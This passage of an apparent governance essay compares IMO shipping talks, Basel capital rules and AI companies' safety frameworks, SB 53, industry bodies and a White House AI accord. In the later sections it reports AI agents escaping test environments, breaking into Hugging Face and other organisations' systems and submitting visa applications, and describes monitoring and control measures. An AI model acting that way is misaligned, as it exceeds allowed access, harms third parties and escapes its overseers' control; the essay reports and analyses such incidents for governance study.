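Governments kept talking through 2026. Nearly 100 delegations gave their views at a meeting that ended on 1 May, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The United States asked the IMO to drop the Net-Zero Framework and repeated that tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", as quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*.

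A working group met in November but did not agree on a text. Most of the states that spoke there still supported the framework's design, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that some delegations also raised a new legal objection, that MARPOL's air pollution annex cannot contain mandatory payments.

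The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for resuming the adjourned meeting, but governments used the day to continue their ordinary session. They held no vote and instead approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. Ships would at first face a single target, which would split into two at a date not yet chosen. Companies that missed the target could invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund, as the framework would have required. The new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

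The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told delegates that the outline "is not agreed text" (The Shipping Tribune, *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*). Negotiators will work on it from 31 March 2027 and meet formally on 8 April. The adjourned session could resume on 15 October 2027, two years after it stopped. Dominguez defended the decision not to vote. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports the argument that forcing a result at the expense of unity would have made it harder to write the guidelines and certify fuels.

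Waiting for unity gives the opponents what they wanted, although Dominguez has a point, since governments would have to enforce the framework themselves and the largest flag registries could undermine it. The treaty allows two thirds of the parties voting to adopt an amendment over the objections of the rest. In practice, governments have come close to requiring unanimity by seeking a text that even the opponents might accept, and this has weakened the proposal.

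According to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*, the October 2025 adjournment also delayed an amendment to the same annex that would set stricter air pollution limits for ships in the northeast Atlantic. The same states adopted that amendment about six months later, and gCaptain reports that the limits will start to apply in 2028. So the procedure still works when no powerful state is determined to stop a change.

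The United States had only one vote and a small share of the world's tonnage, so it could not block the framework unless dozens of other governments voted with it or abstained. It also cannot stop the framework's supporters from charging ships that use their ports. The European Union has made shipping companies pay for emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024. Shipowners would prefer one global price to several regional ones, so further regional charges could eventually bring some opponents back to negotiations at the IMO.

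### Bank capital without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks should have, but unlike shipping rules, these standards have no treaty behind them. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, including profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. The committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force.

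Members of the Basel Committee usually publish a draft, collect comments and negotiate until they reach consensus. Central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the most important standards. Each jurisdiction then has to write the standard into its own law. In the United States, three federal agencies do this by regulation. The European Union needs legislation, and its member governments and Parliament can alter the text. A bank has to follow only the version its own jurisdiction adopts.

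The first agreement owed much to powerful states. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a joint plan for minimum capital. Other countries feared that the two might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London, the main financial centres. Japan agreed to join later that year, and in 1988 the whole committee adopted minimum capital of 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries have since adopted versions of the Basel standards, though most of them have no seat on the committee. They did so partly because investors and foreign supervisors look for compliance. Under American law, for example, a foreign bank's access to the American market depends partly on how well its home country supervises it.

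The latest large revision, which completes the Basel III package, dates from December 2017. Its most disputed part limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own estimates of risk. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets under the standard risk weights but only $55 billion under its own models. The revision requires it to use at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure, or $72.5 billion. If it must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its requirement rises from $5.5 billion to $7.25 billion. American negotiators wanted a higher minimum and France a lower one, which helped delay the agreement by about a year.

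### Peer review and its limits

Since 2012 the committee has checked whether members' rules match its standards. A team of supervisors from other jurisdictions compares a member's rules with the Basel text, questions the officials who wrote those rules and publishes a grade, from compliant to non-compliant. Members have often corrected gaps during a review to get a better grade.

The reviewers can do no more than embarrass members, and large members can put up with that. In December 2014 a review rated the European Union "materially non-compliant", mainly because EU law let banks hold too little capital against some loans to small companies and some derivatives. The EU kept its exemption for those derivatives anyway. In the same month the United States received a better overall grade, "largely compliant".

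Peer review also works poorly against delay, since reviewers have little to compare until a member has written its rules. Members promised to apply the 2017 revision from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic, and the three largest Western jurisdictions all missed the later date.

| Jurisdiction | Timetable | Main departures from the 2017 agreement |
|---|---|---|
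| European Union | Most rules have applied since January 2025; it twice postponed the part on trading risks, to January 2027 | Easier treatment of companies without credit ratings until the end of 2032, and the old exemption for derivatives |
| United Kingdom | Final rules, published in January 2026, set a start date of January 2027, with a year longer for banks' own models of trading risk | Fairly few, apart from the delay |
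| United States | Regulators proposed rules in July 2023, abandoned them and proposed new ones in March 2026 | The 2023 version went beyond the agreement in places; the 2026 version would slightly lower large banks' overall requirements |

The American reversal was the largest. Regulators estimated that the 2023 proposal would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned hard against it, including with television advertisements. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version that would have raised requirements for the very largest banks by about 9 percent, but the agencies never issued it. They started again in March 2026, more than eight years after the agreement.

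British regulators said they had postponed their rules partly to see what the United States would do, and the EU gave a similar reason for delaying its rules on trading risks. Both feared that their banks would lose business to American rivals with lower requirements. They acted like the lobster owner who will stop early only if six neighbours do, although neither had written that condition into the agreement. Canada went further and indefinitely postponed the last increases in its floor.

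These comparisons can make the United States look more lenient than it is. Since 2010, American law has required large banks to meet a minimum based on the standard risk weights, regardless of the results of their own models. Capital also protects a country's own taxpayers even if other countries do not require it, so a government has some reason to adopt the standard on its own. Japan, Switzerland and Australia brought in most of the revision without waiting for the United States.

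The 2017 text remains unamended despite American reluctance, but its largest members have applied it late and unevenly. In Krasner's terms, the regime has weakened because practice has moved away from the text. Keohane expected states to keep using an established regime after its leading member lost interest, and they have.

The committee has since begun to reconsider a standard because powerful members would not apply it. In 2022 it agreed on very high capital requirements for many of the crypto-assets that banks hold, to start in January 2025, and in 2024 it postponed them to January 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to adopt them on that timetable. In November 2025 the committee announced that it would speed up a review of the standard.

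## AI companies' own safety frameworks

Companies that build frontier AI each wrote their own safety framework, and each can change it without asking the others. They began without a common text, whereas the Basel Committee's members agree on one before each writes its own version into law.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has since revised the policy eight times and keeps a public log of the changes, so the policy's history is the easiest to follow.

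### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Level 2 was for the models of 2023 and level 3 for more capable ones. Anthropic left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

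Anthropic was supposed to stop training more powerful models if a model was about to become too capable for the company's safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the levels "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act too.

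The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records these versions. The last column is a judgement about which way each one moved.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards, six months between full evaluations instead of three, and a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly looser |
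| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; confirms that the company may still pause | Little change |
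| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer employees see unredacted reports; the company must disclose when it redacts | Mixed |

Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

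Some of the loosening followed breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not fully kept to version 1.0 of its framework. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some of them left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The company thought these lapses had created very little risk, and a three-day delay is trivial. But it responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval between evaluations, which it could do without any outsider's approval.

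The timing of the May 2025 change makes it more troubling. Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard on 14 May and put level 3 into effect for the first time eight days later. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round its filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may well be right, but a company that can change a standard a week before it has to meet it is only weakly bound by it.

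### What version 3.0 changed

In earlier versions of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with two lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of others and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will argue for the measures on the second list but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

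The two lists differ most at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by nine in a year, doubling the speed would multiply it by 81, because two years of progress would fit into one.

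At that point Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, and test its models systematically for signs of bad intentions. It recommends that the industry go much further, with security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The goals do seem to lead to results, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters by October 2026, almost three months ahead of the target.

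Every three to six months, the company must also publish a Risk Report on its models and explain whether their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval. The trust is a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors.

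Outside experts must review a report only if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a model. Anthropic narrowed the research threshold in July 2026, which also narrowed the conditions for compulsory review. Under the new definition, steady progress does not count as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

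Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were still ambiguous by the time newer models had come out. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

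### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments good enough. He saw this as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, though he thought an open retreat was better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

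The reply that there was no such promise to break is a weak defence. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong forum discussion that predates the rewrite, one contributor pointed out that the policy did not strictly require a pause, but also thought Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

Anthropic could more reasonably argue that it had always called the policy a living document, and that it followed its own procedure and changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. The timing weakens this argument a little. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It published version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later. A company doesn't have to act on an if-then promise until the condition is met, so withdrawing the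 promise shortly before then has much the same effect as breaking it.

The best defence of changing the policy is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies carried on, it might lose its influence and the world would be no safer. The lobster owner made the same complaint about stopping early alone. This is a good reason for the change, but it applied equally in 2023, and Anthropic could have avoided writing the policy that way.

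Anthropic has since slowed down without any rule that clearly required it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company's shares rose about 7 percent that morning (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but the rise gives little sign that investors expected a short pause to be ruinous.

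### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025 to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

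*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this was not much of a commitment and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI needed that response sixteen months later, in August 2026, when it found that a model called Astra might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. Separately, during a test, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

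OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it also made close monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 percent more computing. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it had not been monitoring it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model.

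Anthropic and OpenAI both left the rules for the most dangerous models until last. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it reached that point, and OpenAI was still rewriting its own when it did.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. Under the framework, the company defines "critical capability levels" for its models, runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is nearing one, and prepares a response when it does. The structure is much like that of the other two frameworks.

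### What happens if a rival is reckless

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all include provisions about rivals' behaviour. OpenAI's provision drew attention when *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported it under a headline about rivals releasing high-risk AI. Google DeepMind's is vaguer, and Anthropic's is the most elaborate.

| | Starting position | What changes it | Limits |
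|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Keep the safeguards | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | It must judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Follow the framework | Other companies do not adopt similar measures | None specified |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No promise to delay in a close race | Anthropic has a clear lead, or strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model can show its risks are contained | With a clear lead, it delays until it can show the same; otherwise it matches or exceeds its rivals' safety |

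Anthropic's commitments apply only to models past the automated research threshold. It also promises to make a serious effort to match any rival's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Before 2026, a footnote in version 2.0 of its framework already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the American government to regulate.

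Both commitments depend on what the company knows about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it can prove that a rival lacks them. Anthropic has to delay on account of its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are all being careful. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so most of the time neither condition will be met. OpenAI then keeps its safeguards, while Anthropic decides for itself whether to delay.

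OpenAI's clause also limits how far standards can fall. Suppose companies rate their safeguards out of ten, with OpenAI at eight, and a rival releases a dangerous model at two. OpenAI could go down to three, but not to two. If every other company had the same clause, they could all end up near three, and the least careful company would in effect have set the standard for everyone. They would still not undercut one another to zero. The weak point is that OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk would rise.

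### Three companies and one safeguard

An example with invented numbers shows what such promises can and cannot do. Three companies each decide whether to keep a safeguard that costs $30 million a year. If all three keep it, serious misuse becomes unlikely, which saves each company $50 million in expected lawsuits and lost business. If one drops it, criminals can use that company's model, and each company's saving falls to $10 million. If only one keeps it, none of them saves anything.

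| Companies keeping the safeguard | Yearly result for each that keeps it | Yearly result for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +$20 million | |
| 2 | −$20 million | +$10 million |
| 1 | −$30 million | 0 |
| 0 | | 0 |

If all three companies keep the safeguard, each makes $20 million, and a company that dropped it would make only $10 million. If none keeps it, each makes nothing, and a company that adopted it alone would lose $30 million. Both situations are stable because no company gains by changing its choice alone. If only two keep it, the situation is unstable, because the third would gain by adopting it and either of the other two would gain by dropping it.

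Now suppose each company promises to keep the safeguard if both others do. If all three start with it in place, they will keep it, but if none does, no company's condition is met and all three can honour their promises indefinitely without adopting it.

Companies need to trust each other a lot to get from one situation to the other. If a company must decide before it knows what its rivals will do, and thinks each will independently keep the safeguard with the same probability, keeping it is worthwhile only if that probability is at least about 82 percent. It is harder to be sure of all the rivals when there are more of them, so a company that is 90 percent sure of each of four rivals is only 66 percent sure that all four will keep the safeguard.

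The groundwater pumpers in West Basin avoided this problem with their interim agreement, which was safe to sign first because it required nothing until enough others had signed. The AI companies have no common document to sign, no date on which everyone switches, and nobody responsible for announcing that the condition in their clauses has been met.

The example may also understate the incentive to cheat. Suppose a company that drops the safeguard also wins $15 million of business from its more careful rivals. Dropping it then brings in $25 million, compared with $20 million for keeping it, and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If the others respond by dropping the safeguard too, the first company gains $5 million once and then loses $20 million a year. By the compliance condition, it pays to keep the safeguard if a company values next year's money at 20 percent or more of this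 year's. If the others need two years to notice, the figure is about 45 percent. Most companies value future money more than that, but one that expects next year's leader to stay ahead for good might not.

Anthropic's latest proposal gives a rough idea of the gap between what a company will do alone and what it would accept for everyone. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

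### How alike the frameworks are

Anthropic takes some credit for the spread of safety frameworks, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of its own. Twelve companies had frameworks by 2025, when METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nearly all set capability thresholds and described how the companies would protect their models from theft and misuse. Many of these companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, so imitation was not the only reason they spread.

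*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way that practices spread between companies without any agreement. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but his account is plausible because the companies compete for the same few researchers. This kind of pressure should work best for measures that are cheap and easy to see.

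In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. Even the highest-scoring framework therefore lacked many practices that at least one rival had already adopted, which suggests that the companies were not converging on a common standard.

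The companies' frameworks have sometimes moved in opposite directions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Cyberattacks led OpenAI to halt work on Astra, but Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for them. The frameworks have become similar in form, and the companies share some practices, such as filters against biological weapons, but they have not agreed on which dangers to cover or what should make a company stop.

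### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft.

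The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law lets it weaken the framework without anyone's permission. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered.

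Suppose a company promises to have outsiders test every major model before release. Skipping a test would break the law while that promise stands, but the company can lawfully delete the promise first if it publishes the new text and explains why. The law therefore binds the company to the rule only for as long as the company leaves it in place. FINRA, by contrast, needs a federal regulator's approval for most of its rule changes.

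Someone also has to decide what a company's framework means when its wording is disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI's reading would have been final if the framework were purely voluntary, but SB 53 lets the attorney general take the question to court.

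The law may not cover the companies' most ambitious promises. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May for the same purpose, states that the company's Preparedness Framework will continue to describe practices that go beyond the law. A company could therefore rewrite its voluntary framework without changing the legal one, but SB 53 would still forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

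### One rule or several private ones

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to its policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. Hart would call this a rule of change, here for one company. When Anthropic replaced its pause commitment, its rivals had no vote, did not have to change anything in response, and could not have punished Anthropic for it. The penalty was criticism, mostly from former allies who cared about AI safety.

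The companies are each revising their own private rules in parallel. Their frameworks count as polycentric because the competitor clauses show the companies taking account of one another, but the frameworks don't bind them to a common text. SB 53, which a state legislature wrote, is the only rule here that covers the large developers equally.

Anthropic produced five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026. It could revise its rules far faster than the parties to the ozone treaty or the IMO ever have because it didn't need other organizations' agreement. The speed of these revisions is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a group can change shared rules.

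Anthropic and OpenAI now both want shared rules, which neither can create by editing its own framework. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to others. A useful pause would need several leading developers, along with rules on what starts and ends it and who oversees it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for common safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November.

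## Joint bodies and accords among US AI companies

US AI companies have had one joint body since 2023, and three of them are planning a second. Six of the companies signed a short accord at the White House in September 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry-supported non-profit. Amazon and Meta joined the next year, and each of the six has a seat on the board. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a company that wants to join must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute to the Forum's work.

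The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, while INPO has a budget of about $110 million. That revenue would not pay for anything like INPO's plant visits, and the Forum mostly publishes guidance and supports research. For example, a May 2025 brief described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for more tests or stronger safeguards. A research fund that the Forum now manages supported a 322-question test on laboratory work with viruses. Shared tests let companies compare results without first agreeing on what result should stop a release.

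In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to warn one another about dangers. *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information it covers: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; attempts to steal or tamper with models; and dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information and had used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures and does not identify any safeguard that a company changed because of a warning. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership.

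Agreeing to share warnings is easier than agreeing to most rule changes. The same trick often defeats several companies' filters, so a company that reports one can expect useful warnings in return. Reporting it also requires the company to give up little that customers pay for. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the members could adopt a rule requiring a large sacrifice.

The Forum does not seem able to make members change their practices. It identifies good practices and helps develop standards, but its annual report mentions no duty to follow its guidance and no penalty for ignoring it. An expelled company would lose the warnings and some reputation, but it could still sell its models, much as an expelled chemical company can still sell chemicals.

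### Break-ins during safety tests

Pressure for stronger measures grew after July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta had also disclosed an incident. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in.

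The break-ins affected AI companies somewhat as Three Mile Island affected nuclear operators. One company's failure led to calls for rules on all of them, so each had more reason to care how its rivals ran their tests.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Also in July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most capable models before companies release them. He modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, and wanted the industry to provide most of its funding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea together. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to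 launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The three had originally wanted federal oversight, which would have brought the plan closer to FINRA. Until then, Washington had offered only voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June invited developers to give security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but it gave the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In August the White House met the largest companies and agreed on another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers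 were unhappy that the framework's rules were private.

White House officials then drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李 of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need to expand and Meta competes with the companies that wanted the regulator. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

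By 李's account, the working group wants the new body to do four things:

- support outside testing of models before their release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The third task could change the most. A body with authority to decide what such promises require could settle disputes like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI without a court, and it could issue a new interpretation that applied to every member. It would resemble the arbiter in Hadfield and Weingast's model, who classifies conduct and leaves punishment to others.

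The group had not decided whether the new body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group had not settled the membership either. It did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though it might later include any whose models became capable enough. The new body would define which models counted as frontier models.

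Enforcement is the largest gap. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had specified what powers the authority would have. Brokers obey FINRA largely because federal law makes expulsion ruinous. Without a similar law, or customers and insurers who require membership, an AI company could leave the authority and keep operating.

According to the latest published accounts, from late September, the working group was considering possible leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

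### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In fewer than 400 words, they agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

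1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure that the company acts on them.

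The promise about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's break-ins. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The two executives who had opposed a federal regulator therefore did much to produce the voluntary alternative. That may help explain why six rivals could agree within days and why they agreed to no penalties.

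Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Microsoft is developing its own models and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord has no procedure for admitting them.

Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" and called the accord "morally binding", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI was less enthusiastic and said the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework". Even Musk's description overstates how much the companies will check one another, since each picks its own auditor. Nuclear operators inspect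 each other through INPO, but no AI company inspects another under the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

### Adding dates

The signatories had set no timetable. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action was a response to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents, according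 to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
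| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for building technical controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by a committee of independent directors (a goal only) | January 2027 |

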